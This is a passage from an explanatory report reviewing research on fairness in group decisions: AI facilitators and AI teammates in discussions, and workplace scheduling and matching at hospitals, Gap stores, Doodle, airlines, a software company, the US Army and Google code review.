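Each group completed one task without AI and the other with one of two systems based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first system questioned the majority's view after every eight messages, for example by asking about a risk that nobody had mentioned. The second also let the junior send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The researchers told only the junior about this channel, so the seniors couldn't tell which objections came from a person.

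| Juniors' average results | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also passes on the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The AI's counterarguments left psychological safety, the feeling that one can disagree without being punished for it, roughly unchanged. But they made juniors more satisfied and less likely to feel marginalized. One junior said that with the AI disagreeing too, they no longer felt like the only one who stood out.

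When the AI also passed on their views, juniors felt less psychologically safe and more marginalized than with no AI. They typed more but sent about as many messages as before, and the increase in typing was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence that they participated more is therefore weaker than the evidence that they felt less safe.

Interviews suggest an explanation. One senior said of the system, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Ignoring a counterargument that the AI had produced on its own did no harm, but if the idea came from a junior, the junior saw the group dismiss it and couldn't defend it without revealing that it was theirs. Juniors also had to follow the discussion, write to the AI and wait for its next turn, by which time the conversation might have moved on. Some felt that the AI's version of their point was too formal or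 no longer sounded like them.

Only 12 juniors used each system, and they played an assigned role for 20 minutes. Real juniors have careers at stake, so they might value the protection more. But neither system did much to help juniors get the decisions they wanted, since about 80% of all group decisions matched the seniors' preference.

*The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports an experiment with 905 people in which contrarian AI personas lowered psychological safety and the quality of discussion. People often didn't realize that these personas were AI, whereas Lee and colleagues labeled their system and had it ask gentle questions. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which feature explains the contrasting results. Still, a team that wants an AI critic would be wise to label it and keep it polite.

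### Why anonymity can fail in a small group

An anonymous objection could come from almost anyone in a company of 2,000, but the author is easier to identify in a group of three seniors and one junior. Each senior knows they didn't write it, and if the other two seniors have already backed the plan, only the junior is left. The content can also reveal the author. If an anonymous message complains about a meeting at three in the morning, everyone on Eli's team knows who sent it.

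Even an anonymous objection shows that someone in the group disagrees. Lee and colleagues mixed the junior's views with the AI's own counterarguments to hide this too. As a result, the group no longer knew that a colleague held the view, which is often the main reason to take it seriously. A junior who always speaks through the AI also gets no credit for being right, and so has less chance to build the reputation that would make colleagues listen next time.

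The disguise depended on keeping the private channel secret from the seniors. In a real company they would probably find out, and might then suspect the junior whenever the AI said something that suited the junior. They could even blame the junior for objections the AI had made up.

Shen, McMahan and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Say This for Me?*, tried a different approach with 16 people who met in person, wearing mixed-reality headsets that showed them all a virtual character called Bob sitting at the table. Someone who hesitated to speak could privately choose a topic and a type of remark, such as a challenge, and then pick one of three points the system suggested. Bob waited for a pause, raised his hand and made the point without saying who had chosen it.

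The researchers compared Bob with an anonymous text board that the whole group could see. Half of the 16 participants said they had used Bob to make a point they didn't make aloud, and three said the same of the text board. Three of Bob's remarks led to exchanges among several people, while no post on the text board did. Any member could use Bob, so listeners had reason to think a person was behind the remarks, which may be why they responded.

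Participants still worried about Bob's timing, who owned the remark, and whether Bob would rephrase it faithfully. Shen and colleagues call their results preliminary, and 16 people are too few to show that the method makes anyone safer. But users approved the point before Bob made it, and Lee and colleagues also recommend letting people preview and edit the AI's wording and choose when it appears.

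### Facilitators that draw people out

An assistant can also encourage quiet members to speak for themselves. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tested this with 281 groups of five that had to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The task was a hidden profile, in which the best option becomes clear only when members pool what they know.

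If each favorable fact counts as 1 and each unfavorable one as −1, the full set of 30 facts about the cities gives Eldoron 6 points, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member saw only some of the facts, and in every member's set Myloria came first with 3 points while Eldoron had 1 or 2, so a group that voted on first impressions would unanimously choose Myloria, the wrong city.

Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message at the start encouraging them to share information. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o. The facilitator was given none of the facts and was told to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons.

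| | No help | One message | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Facts shared in the group favored Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with the AI facilitator shared about three more facts than groups with no help, and about two and a half more than groups with a human facilitator. The gain came mainly from people who would otherwise have contributed nothing new. The AI addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, for example to say that the group hadn't heard from them yet, while human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI would do better than a trained professional.

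The extra facts didn't lead to better decisions. The conditions did not differ statistically significantly in how often groups chose Eldoron, and in every condition many groups had enough facts to identify it as the best city but chose another. Groups' decisions were more closely related to what members had said about Myloria, the city each member had favored at the start, than to what they had said about the other two. If Eli alone knows that slot A clashes with a software release, a good facilitator may get him to mention it, but colleagues who already prefer slot A may give it too little weight.

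The facilitator didn't change how people rated the experience either. Groups gave similarly high ratings for how much their members could contribute and influence the decision, whatever help they had, if any. Yet in 61% of the groups with no help, at least one member added no new fact. Alsobay and colleagues averaged the ratings within each group, which could hide one dissatisfied member among four satisfied ones.

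### Feeling included without speaking more

In a second large trial, facilitation had almost the opposite effect. People liked it, but it didn't make participation more equal. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three held five-minute discussions about how to divide money between charities. Their answers determined how the researchers split a real donation of $7,200.

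The larger of the two studies, with 225 groups, compared having no facilitator with having one of two facilitators that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One mostly summarized, while the other watched for problems, such as agreement without reasons, and responded with questions. Neither significantly increased agreement, perhaps because there was little room for improvement. The median group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after its first-round discussion.

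Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and often said that it made the discussion more inclusive. The transcripts don't support this impression, which Parisi and colleagues call an "illusion of inclusion". The variance in how many messages each person sent, a measure of inequality, was 2.22 with no facilitator, 2.39 with the summarizing one and 2.14 with the questioning one. Groups also sent slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present.

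People who praised the assistant's inclusiveness may have meant something that message counts can't measure. A member whose single comment appears in the facilitator's summary may reasonably feel included, even if they speak no more than before. So developers of a shared assistant shouldn't take such praise as evidence that quiet members are contributing more.

The facilitators also affected where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points smaller with the questioning facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points smaller with the summarizing one. The transcripts suggest that facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating the splits people proposed. This analysis was exploratory and needs confirmation. If it holds, a facilitator could help a lone member by repeating their proposal or harm them by repeating someone else's. The group might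 not notice either effect, because its level of agreement would look the same.

These trials measured different things, so their results don't conflict. Alsobay and colleagues counted new facts in ten-minute discussions among five people, where some members could easily contribute nothing. In the five-minute discussions among three people, there was less silence to begin with. A team has good reason to record separately what members contribute, what the group decides and how members feel about it, since each changed without the others in these trials.

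### When the AI takes up the conversation

An AI participant can also take up space that people would otherwise use. In the charity study, the summarizing facilitator wrote an average of 186 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote 128. In the smaller study, which compared models, Gemini wrote 539 words to the group's 116. Participants preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote less than half as much as either. A company that chose an assistant by popularity could get one that leaves its staff less room to talk.

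*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, a paper that Nia Nixon and colleagues published in July 2026, examined how an AI teammate affects relations between the people in a group. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), students in 33 small groups decided whether to send a rescue team up a mountain to save a stranded climber. Seventeen groups had three students. The other 16 had two students and an AI teammate, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and had instructions to behave like a peer.

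The AI was the most talkative member of all 16 groups it joined, but its messages contained less new information than the students' did. Software also scored how much each student took up what others had said, which averaged 0.065 in groups with the AI and 0.098 in groups without it. Students' own contributions also had less effect on what others said in groups with the AI (0.068 against 0.099). Students who worked with the AI felt that influence was less equally shared. They also reported a weaker sense of belonging (4.58 against 5.27), though that difference was of borderline statistical significance.

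The design makes it hard to say how much of this the AI caused. Groups with the AI had two students, while the others had three, so each student had one other student to respond to instead of two. That alone may have reduced exchanges between people. According to SmarterArticles, the researchers acknowledge this problem. Comparing groups of three students with and without an added AI would be closer to office work, where a shared assistant usually joins a team without replacing anyone.

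Among the AI groups in Nixon's study, students felt less valued the more the AI talked (a correlation of −0.52). These groups all had the same number of people, so group size can't explain the result. But the correlation comes from only 16 groups, and the cause could run the other way, since an AI may talk more when the students have little to say to each other. Two randomized experiments in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) also found that exposure to AI affects how human teammates talk and relate to each other, so the evidence for such effects doesn't come from Nixon's study alone.

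Nixon and colleagues found no sign that the difference grew during the discussion, which lasted about 18 minutes. The result may differ with longer contact. *Out of sync* (2026) followed groups that worked with an AI teammate for five weeks and found that people's views of their team's collaboration could improve while they still rated the AI as unhelpful. People can apparently learn to work well around an assistant they don't value. The finding doesn't show whether the quietest member of each group also came to view the collaboration more favorably.

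### Protecting an outcome and protecting a voice

A floor changes what a member gets even if they never speak up and nobody agrees with them, so it suits people who are new, tired of objecting or asleep during the discussion. But it works only when there is something to divide, such as turns, bugs or a year of meeting slots. A team hiring one contractor can't give the junior a quarter of the decision. A floor also doesn't help the team learn what the member knows.

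Helping a member to speak is the only way to bring out what nobody else knows, such as a nursery's closing time or an unnoticed clash with a release, and it can be useful even in a single decision. But the group can still ignore what the member says. Lee and colleagues' experiment with juniors shows that being ignored after such help can be worse than getting no help, because a person who had kept quiet now has evidence that their view doesn't count.

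An assistant could narrow the gap by guaranteeing members a response as well as a chance to speak. Lee and colleagues suggest that it could ask every member for a short reply to an objection before the group votes. This resembles the software check that made personal agents read their messages before placing an order. People may answer carelessly, though, if the assistant asks too often. On Eli's team, the assistant could delay booking until his colleagues had answered his objection to slot A. They could still outvote him that week, so he would also need a guaranteed share of good slots over the year.

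These experiments tested the two kinds of protection separately. They don't show whether juniors would speak more freely if they knew decisions couldn't always go against them, or whether colleagues would listen less to someone whose share was already safe.

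## Workplace evidence on scheduling

Hospitals and shops have to fill shifts at night, on weekends and at Christmas, and offices have to find meeting times for busy people. Most of the evidence on how they do this is about arrangements made by people. Software had a limited role. The clothing retailer Gap used a program that filled shifts to match a labor budget, and the polling site Doodle showed people each other's answers.

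### What health workers call fair

*Developing nurse and midwife centred rostering principles using co-design* cites a review of 46 published roster policies, all of which included fairness as an aim and none of which explained what it meant. In the paper's own study, managers overwhelmingly said that they tried to handle requests fairly, while many nurses and midwives felt that the same colleagues always got what they asked for. These are impressions, and checking them would require counting each person's requests and how many the manager granted.

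Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, interviewed three nurses and then surveyed 51 health workers, nearly all in Germany. When the survey asked what makes shift scheduling fair, 25 respondents mentioned only equality, 11 mentioned only need, and 11 mentioned both. Nobody mentioned rewarding past effort.

The same people then judged 18 short scenarios in which they and a colleague wanted the same day off. Each person had a reason based on need (such as a doctor's appointment), equality (few requests granted recently) or past effort (often covering for sick colleagues). Participants rated the fairness of each decision from 1 to 7.

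| Reason | Average rating when it won | Average rating when it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Need | 5.06 | 4.07 |
| Equality | 4.57 | 4.68 |
| Past effort | 4.11 | 4.99 |

So people who had named equality as the general principle preferred to settle particular conflicts by need. An assistant that only counted days off would follow their general principle but could refuse someone a doctor's appointment because a colleague had had one day off fewer. The scenarios did not cover length of service, so the low ratings for past effort don't show what health workers think of seniority.

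Deciding by need has drawbacks too. One of the nurses, who was young and had no children, said colleagues had told her she could easily work 12 or 13 days in a row. Another did not want to tell everybody why she needed to swap a shift. A member who keeps an illness private could lose out to one with a well-known childcare problem.

Uhde and colleagues also varied who made the decision. Participants gave an average rating of 4.84 to decisions the two colleagues reached together and 4.33 to decisions by a computer system. The evidence for this difference is weaker than for the ranking of reasons, since a two-sided test on the published statistic gives a p-value of about 0.075. The scenarios also made discussion look easy, because they described the colleagues as being on neutral terms and always ended in agreement. One interviewed nurse, however, said that people swap more readily with colleagues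 they like. Telling two members to sort out a conflict themselves may therefore favor the one with more friends on the team.

Uhde and colleagues propose that software should keep wishes and free weekends roughly equal, point out conflicts and list the legal solutions, but leave the choice to the people involved. If they can't agree, the system could draw lots or compare how often each has won before. Comparing past wins raises questions about how long an old loss should count and how to treat part-timers. People with equal numbers of shifts can also have unequal workloads. In Cao, Wu and Tang's *Task Allocation Under High Workload*, Chinese hospital nurses wanted managers to allocate tasks by actual workload and follow clear rotation rules.

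### When nurses choose their own shifts

Under self-scheduling, nurses fill in the roster themselves, within limits on staffing and rest. This helps people whose needs a planner would not know about. A nurse interviewed for *The effect of schedule management empowerment on hospital attractivity and nurses’ loyalty* described single mothers who arranged their shifts to have as many days as possible with their children.

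But somebody still has to work the unpopular shifts, and when sign-up is first come, first served, those shifts go to whoever signs up last. If the December roster opens at nine in the morning, a nurse who has just finished a night shift is asleep, and by the time she wakes up, the chance to have Christmas Eve off may be gone. An assistant can avoid this by collecting requests until a deadline and ignoring the order in which they arrived.

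People can still ask for too much when there is a deadline. In *I don’t think there’s necessarily a one size fits all*, a study of nurse scheduling, one nurse said she would probably choose not to work weekends if she could, but that this would be unfair to whoever had to replace her. If a system grants whatever people request, nurses with this concern work more weekends than nurses without it. A participant in Uhde and colleagues' study said they would draw lots if a colleague always insisted on time off.

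### The experiment in Gap stores

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) gives better evidence on cause and effect. It reports an experiment in 28 Gap stores around San Francisco and Chicago. Between November 2015 and August 2016, 19 stores introduced five changes and nine did not. The researchers assigned 25 stores at random. The other three had helped to develop the changes and kept them.

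1. An app let staff swap shifts without going through a manager.
2. Managers set more regular start and end times for the store's shifts.
3. They tried to give each person the same days and times every week.
4. They offered a core group a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week.
5. Thirteen of the 19 stores received extra staff hours at times when more staff seemed likely to raise sales.

All 28 stores also had to publish schedules two weeks ahead and stop using on-call shifts, which managers could cancel at a few hours' notice. The experiment can't measure the effect of those two rules, because the comparison stores followed them too.

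The Gap study also doesn't test scheduling software. Gap's program kept filling each store's budgeted hours with people who had said they were available. When managers applied the changes, they usually overrode part or all of its schedule.

| | With the changes | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts that started or ended at least 15 minutes off schedule | 41% | 46% |
| Average scheduled hours per week | 16.6 | 17.7 |
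| Staff reporting input into which days they worked | 75% | 66% |
| Staff reporting input into how many hours they worked | 53% | 42% |

The figures on input come from a survey that about half the staff answered. Schedules became somewhat steadier, but a lot of instability remained. Changes in the number of shoppers explained only 30% of the variation in weekly staff hours, and managers blamed decisions at headquarters, such as last-minute changes to promotions. An assistant that received the same late changes would have to pass them on to somebody.

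The 2018 report estimated that the experiment raised median sales in the stores by 7%. *Doing Well by Doing Good*, a later analysis, estimates that sales rose by 3.3% while labor fell by 1.8%, which raised productivity by 5.1%.

Hourly workers earn less when they work less, and about half the part-timers said they wanted more hours. Some of the reduction may have been voluntary, since people worked about an hour less than scheduled in weeks when they used the swap app. But swapping can't explain why the published schedules were already about an hour shorter.

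The 77 part-timers who received the guarantee saw their average working week rise from 21 hours to 26. Early analyses suggested that this did not take hours from other part-timers. However, managers chose who received the guarantee, and the 77 were older and had worked at Gap longer than the rest. The changes also improved retention among experienced staff but not overall. About a third of the sales and stock staff in the 28 stores had been there for less than six months, and there is little sign that these newer workers, who were probably the least secure, gained as much.

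The swap app had limits too. Staff took 72% of the shifts posted at least a week ahead, but only 30% of those posted less than a day ahead. Overnight shifts and weekend closings were harder to hand off. Among survey respondents whose posted shift nobody took, 71% said they had worked it themselves. Swapping helps when two people want each other's hours, so it does little for someone who has only bad shifts to offer.

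Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* states that women of color are disproportionately likely to have schedules that algorithms change to match expected demand. Equitable Growth is a research organization that helped fund the Gap study. The statement about women of color concerns who has these schedules and doesn't show that the software treats two people in the same store differently. Showing that would require records of the shifts each person wanted and got.

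### What people say when others can see their answers

On Doodle, an organizer lists possible meeting times and each participant marks the ones they can manage. Participants can see earlier answers in an open poll but not in a hidden one. *Strategic Voting Behavior in Doodle Polls* (Zou, Meir and Parkes, 2015) compared 345,297 open polls with 7,390 hidden ones, all created in the United States between July and September 2011.

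People marked 53% of the times as available in open polls, where participants could see each other's answers, and 39% in hidden ones. *Doodle Around the World* (Reinecke, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) found almost the same gap across more than 1.5 million polls from 211 countries. The gap suggests that people consider more than their calendars when they mark a time as available. However, organizers chose which kind of poll to use, so the two kinds may have involved somewhat different events.

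The extra yeses went mainly to very popular and very unpopular times. Zou and colleagues looked at people who answered eleventh and accepted a time that all ten before them had accepted. The table gives the percentage who also accepted times that fewer of those ten had accepted.

| Earlier participants who had accepted the time | Open poll | Hidden poll |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 8% | 5% |
| 1 of 10 | 20% | 9% |
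| 5 of 10 | 51% | 66% |
| 8 of 10 | 70% | 69% |

Zou and colleagues suggest that people accept a popular time to be cooperative, and one with almost no chance of winning to look flexible at little risk. Accepting a time with middling support is riskier because the extra vote could make it win. When they simulated people who behaved this way, the results resembled the real polls. They also tested whether people skip times with little chance of winning or vote strategically against the current leader, but neither explanation fit.

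An assistant that reads such a poll can't tell whether people marked a time because it suits them or to be polite. Suppose Eli's team runs an open poll, and everyone at first marks only the slots they scored 6 or higher. Slot B suits all five people, slot A suits Eli's four colleagues, and slot C suits only Eli. If Eli also marks A to seem helpful, A and B tie. If the assistant settles ties by choosing the earlier slot, it books A, which Eli scored at 1. Under a perpetual voting rule, this would count as a win for Eli.

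Generosity can also hurt the others. If Eli marks only B and C, and his four colleagues mark C to seem helpful, C ties with B. Choosing C would lower the team's total score from 34 to 26. *How Well Do Doodle Polls Do?* (Alrawi, Anthony and Chung, 2016) shows in theory that meeting times can get worse when people answer more generously and better when they answer more protectively.

The order of answers also matters. *Togedule* (2025), which describes a meeting scheduler built on a language model, cites a finding by Romero and colleagues that people who answer early narrow the options for those who answer later. That study used more than 1.3 million Doodle polls, according to *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (2024). *Understanding Group Event Scheduling via the OutWithFriendz Mobile Application* (2017), a field study of another scheduling app, also found that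 later voters had less availability and followed earlier votes more closely. Zou and colleagues found that later answers agreed more with earlier ones even in hidden polls, though less strongly, so imitation isn't the whole explanation. Busy people may answer late and have only the most popular times left.

Togedule's scheduler shows every option to the first people who answer, then gradually removes unpopular times so that later participants have less to check. But a person who answers last because they were asleep might never see the one time that suits them. Romero and colleagues also found that groups were more likely to find an agreeable time if the poll hid a few of the people with the least availability. As with the optional attendees in Muses-Bench, a high success rate can come from ignoring the people who are hardest to fit in.

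Scheduling habits also differ between countries. Reinecke and colleagues found that people in more individualist countries tended to answer later and accept more times, while people in more collectivist countries accepted fewer but agreed on more of them. Participants took an average of about 45 hours to answer in Germany, and between 14 and 19 hours in Bulgaria, South Korea, Lebanon and Vietnam. These are averages for countries, and the data didn't include what the meetings were for or who was senior to whom. But on an international team, an assistant could mistake a late answer for lack of interest, or a short list of times for unwillingness to compromise.

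Hiding the answers would relieve the pressure but make agreement harder. Everyone could agree on about 20% of the times in open polls but only 11% in hidden ones. An assistant could first ask each person privately whether each time is "convenient", "possible if necessary" or "impossible", and show people the totals only if it found no good time. The Doodle studies didn't test this arrangement.

### Who stays up late

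The Doodle studies don't report each participant's local time for the proposed meetings, so they can't show who has to meet at inconvenient hours when offices are far apart. Simple arithmetic shows how unequal that burden can become.

Suppose a team has six people in San Francisco, four in London and one in Singapore. In summer, it could meet at these times:

| Slot | San Francisco | London | Singapore |
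|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 a.m. | 4 p.m. | 11 p.m. |
| 2 | 3 p.m. | 11 p.m. | 6 a.m. |
| 3 | Midnight | 8 a.m. | 3 p.m. |

If the team always picks the slot that disturbs the fewest people, the member in Singapore stays up late every week. Rotating through all three slots gives every member one late night in three weeks, although the member in Singapore also has to start at six once. But the team's total over those three weeks rises from 3 late nights to 11, because the other two slots disturb more people.

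As a compromise, the team could hold a minimum share of its meetings at a reasonable hour for the member in Singapore. If every fourth weekly meeting were at midnight in San Francisco, that member would have 13 fewer late nights a year, and each of the six people in San Francisco would have 13 more. Some teams might prefer to excuse the distant member from some meetings and take their comments in writing, as long as someone reads them before the team decides.

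An assistant that knows where members live can count how many of each person's meetings fall outside, say, 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. local time. Unlike a poll, this count doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to complain. It can still misjudge how inconvenient a meeting is for a particular person, since some people like evening calls and others have to collect a child at four.

### Seniority bidding

Many airlines assign work to pilots and cabin crew by seniority. Crew members submit their preferences for the coming month, and the airline's software fills them in order of length of service, so the newest members get what is left.

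This is openly unequal, but it has advantages. Everyone knows their position in the queue, a manager can't favor friends, and nobody has to disclose an illness or a childcare problem. Members also gain nothing by exaggerating, which is true of few procedures under Gibbard's theorem. People who stay long enough reach the top. At Gap, long-serving staff were also more likely to get the guaranteed hours, but through managers' choices, and a new employee would find those harder to predict or challenge than a fixed queue.

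The main objection to seniority is that it doesn't account for need. Suppose a senior pilot values having Christmas off at 6 and New Year at 5, while a junior pilot with a small child values them at 10 and 1. The senior pilot takes Christmas and the junior pilot gets New Year, for a combined score of 7. Swapping the holidays would raise the score to 15, but the senior pilot has no reason to offer the swap.

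People can also wait many years for their promised turn. If an airline has 100 pilots, doesn't grow, and loses three from the top of the list each year, a new pilot needs about 17 years to reach the middle. Parents may not get their pick of the holidays until their children have left home. Someone who changes employer usually starts again at the bottom.

Seniority works much worse for meetings than for shifts, because the first person to choose a shift leaves the others for colleagues, while the first to choose a meeting time sets it for everyone. If any of Eli's four colleagues is the most senior, the team meets at slot A every week, and if Eli is, it meets at slot C.

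An employer can keep a seniority queue for holidays and still share out the best days. For example, it could move anyone who had Christmas off to the back of the queue for the following Christmas. Senior staff would still choose first among those who had worked the previous Christmas, and new hires would know they wouldn't have to wait 17 years for a Christmas off.

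## Workplace evidence on matching people to work and to each other

When a company matches engineers with managers, both sides have preferences, whereas only the staff do when a hospital fills a shift. *Stable Matching on the Job?* (Cowgill, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google, the US Army and the International Monetary Fund have all used a procedure called deferred acceptance for two-sided matches.

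### Deferred acceptance

Each worker ranks the managers, and each manager ranks the workers. In the version where workers apply, a computer then goes through these steps:

1. Every worker applies to the manager at the top of their list.
2. Each manager provisionally keeps the applicant they rank highest and turns the others down.
3. Every worker without a place applies to the next manager on their list.
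4. Each manager compares the new applicants with the one they have kept, keeps the best and turns the rest down.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until nobody gets turned down. The provisional matches then become final.

The mathematicians Gale and Shapley (2013) proved in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, first published in 1962, that the result is always stable, meaning that no worker and manager would both rather have each other than the partners they got. If a worker prefers some other manager, they must already have applied to that manager, who turned them down for someone they liked more. Managers only exchange an applicant for one they like more, so this manager still prefers the person they have.

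Suppose three workers and three managers submit these lists:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker W1 | M1 | M2 | M3 |
| Worker W2 | M2 | M3 | M1 |
| Worker W3 | M3 | M1 | M2 |
| Manager M1 | W2 | W3 | W1 |
| Manager M2 | W3 | W1 | W2 |
| Manager M3 | W1 | W2 | W3 |

If the workers apply, each applies to a different manager, so the procedure ends after one round. Every worker gets their first choice and every manager gets their last. The match is still stable. M1 would rather have W2, for example, but W2 already has their first choice. If the managers apply instead, every manager gets their first choice and every worker gets their last.

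A third match, W1 with M2, W2 with M3 and W3 with M1, gives all six people their second choice. It is also stable, but neither version of the procedure finds it. Gale and Shapley proved that the side that applies does at least as well as it would in any other stable match. Applicants also can't gain by submitting a false list, though the other side sometimes can. The choice of which side applies, a technical setting few employees would see, can therefore determine whose wishes come first.

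### A worker whom every manager ranks last

Now suppose all three managers rank the workers in the order W1, W2, W3, perhaps because W3 joined last week and nobody knows them yet. The workers all rank the managers in the order M1, M2, M3. In the first round, all three workers apply to M1, who keeps W1. The other two then apply to M2, who keeps W2, and W3 ends up with M3.

W3 would prefer M1 or M2, but both of them prefer the worker they have. A match is unstable only if a manager and a worker would both rather switch to each other. No manager would switch to a worker whom every manager ranks last, so giving that worker even their least preferred manager can't make the match unstable. Stability also rules out a rotation that would give W3 a turn with M1, because M1 and W1 would then prefer each other. If the company repeats the procedure every quarter with the same lists, W3 gets M3 every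 time.

Stability can also be impossible when an assistant pairs members of a single group with each other, for instance as mentoring partners. Gale and Shapley give an example with four roommates that also applies to colleagues. Ana most wants to work with Ben, Ben with Cleo, and Cleo with Ana, and all three rank Eli last. Whoever is paired with Eli will want to leave, and one of the other two will always prefer that person to their current partner. An assistant that sets up such pairs might do better to fix them for a month and then rotate.

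### An internal job market at a software company

Cowgill and colleagues studied a large American software company whose employees changed teams after a fixed term, usually about a year. 318 workers and 517 managers ranked each other, and the company matched them using the version of the matching procedure in which workers apply.

The company also had a score for every possible match. Its analysts used past data to estimate how well a worker with certain skills would do in a certain job, and senior executives helped decide how much weight to give results such as sales and customer satisfaction. With the lists and the scores, Cowgill and colleagues could calculate what other methods would have produced.

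| Method | Company's average score (maximum 1) | Average place on the worker's list |
|---|---|---|
| Company chooses the highest total score | 0.80 | 3.33 |
| Deferred acceptance | 0.63 | 1.17 |
| Random | 0.60 | 3.36 |

The company's preferred assignment scored a third higher than a random one, but workers liked it no better. The places in the last column look good even for the random assignment because people ranked only about a tenth of their options, and the rest tied for last. The company's assignment would have given 88% of people a partner they hadn't ranked, while only 6% got one under deferred acceptance.

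The averages for workers were the same whichever side applied, so complete reversals like the one in the example may be rare in practice.

Workers and the company wanted different things partly because workers preferred jobs where they could practice skills they hoped to improve, while the company's score was higher for people who could already do the job. Most of the skills workers wanted were general, such as a programming language, and would also help them find work elsewhere. An assistant that followed the company's score would keep giving people tasks they had already mastered, and a new hire with one strong skill might never get to learn a second.

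Cowgill and colleagues also found that the market tended to pair strong workers with strong managers, while the company preferred to spread them out. The difference was slight, with an average gap in quality between worker and manager, on their measure, of 0.63 in the market and 0.67 in the company's assignment. But it disadvantages weaker employees, who are left with the weaker managers when everyone chooses freely.

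Letting people choose therefore lowered the company's score by about a fifth of the best attainable score. The score measures job performance but not the cost of replacing people who quit, which was one of the company's reasons for creating the market. The rankings show that people preferred their matches but can't show how many would otherwise have left.

### The US Army's experiment

The Army has figures on which officers left. *An Experimental Evaluation of Deferred Acceptance* (Davis, Greenberg and Jones, 2023) reports a randomized trial with 9,577 officers due to change jobs in 2020. The officers belonged to 115 markets, each for one rank and occupation. In randomly chosen markets, the Army matched officers to units using the deferred acceptance algorithm, with officers as the applicants. In the others, staff called career managers matched them by hand.

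In both kinds of market, career managers usually started with the roughly 10% of officers who had special circumstances, such as a spouse also in the Army. This resembles removing the slots Eli can't attend before applying any rule to the rest.

Deferred acceptance reduced the share of officers with "justified envy" from 9.6% to 6.4%. An officer has justified envy if they ranked another job above their own and the unit offering that job ranked them above the officer it got. Some cases remained because career managers could overrule the algorithm and didn't use it in every market where they were supposed to. This measure has the same weakness as stability, because an officer whom every unit ranks last can't have justified envy.

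In the first year, about 5.5% of officers in the deferred acceptance markets left the Army, compared with 6.6% in the others. By the second year the difference had shrunk to 0.3 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. On average, the algorithm had no detectable effect on performance ratings or promotions.

The fixed procedure helped officers more when their career manager was new to the job. Their first-year retention rose by 1.9 percentage points and their chance of promotion by 2.9 percentage points. Such a procedure seems to help most when it replaces a beginner's judgment.

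Davis and colleagues think that private arrangements limited the benefits. In both kinds of market, about 45% of matches were between an officer and a unit that had ranked each other first. Mutual liking could explain that, so they looked at units offering several identical jobs, where an officer had no reason to prefer one listing to another. Officers still put first the listing for which the unit had ranked them first far more often than chance would predict, so the two had apparently talked beforehand.

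The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, tells officers that those who contact units early have a better chance of getting the job they want. An officer with few contacts, or one stationed many time zones away, may find early contact harder. The matching algorithm treats every submitted list alike, but it can't correct for the conversations that shaped them.

The Army has since adopted deferred acceptance in all its internal markets. In *From Participation to Domination*, Prueitt (2026), a former career manager, offers units tactics for doing well in them. According to the Army Talent Management Task Force's *Talent Management Annual Report 2021* (2023), 69% of officers in one later round got one of their top three choices and 83% got one of their top ten. These figures would be the same even if the remaining 17% were largely the same people at every move.

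### Who reviews code at Google

Teams also match people to much smaller tasks, such as code review, in which an engineer asks a colleague to check a change to a program before it goes into the shared code. Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues (2023), in *Systemic Gender Inequities in Who Reviews Code*, found that the median woman among Google's full-time software engineers completed 162 reviews in 2019, while the median man completed 215. After adjustment for role, level, length of service, type of job and team, women did 16.8% fewer reviews.

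Doing fewer code reviews may not be a disadvantage. When 178 Google engineers sorted 75 tasks into categories, code review was the task they most often described as taking a lot of time and contributing little to performance ratings. But reviewers learn how the code works and show colleagues what they know.

Authors picked 84% of reviewers themselves. Women did 16.3% fewer reviews than men when people assigned reviews by hand, and 6.5% fewer when a tool meant to rotate reviewers assigned them. Teams were not randomly assigned to use the tool, so those that used it may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that rotation removes much of the gap.

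Google also had a recommender that suggested code reviewers. Murphy-Hill and colleagues examined routine changes across the whole codebase, for which the recommender picked the reviewer. Women had 26.8% lower odds than men of being assigned one of these changes to review. The recommender used data on who had formal responsibility for the files, who held a certificate in the programming language, and who had changed or reviewed the files before. None of these factors measures gender, but women were less likely to have responsibility for the code they worked on and less likely to hold a certificate.

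The way the software counted earlier changes mattered too. An engineer who had made a two-line change and a one-line change got twice as much credit as one who had made a single three-line change. Women submitted 16.9% fewer changes than men, and theirs were typically 7.3% larger. Eli could lose credit the same way if he submitted a day's work all at once before his colleagues woke up.

### How past assignments shape future ones

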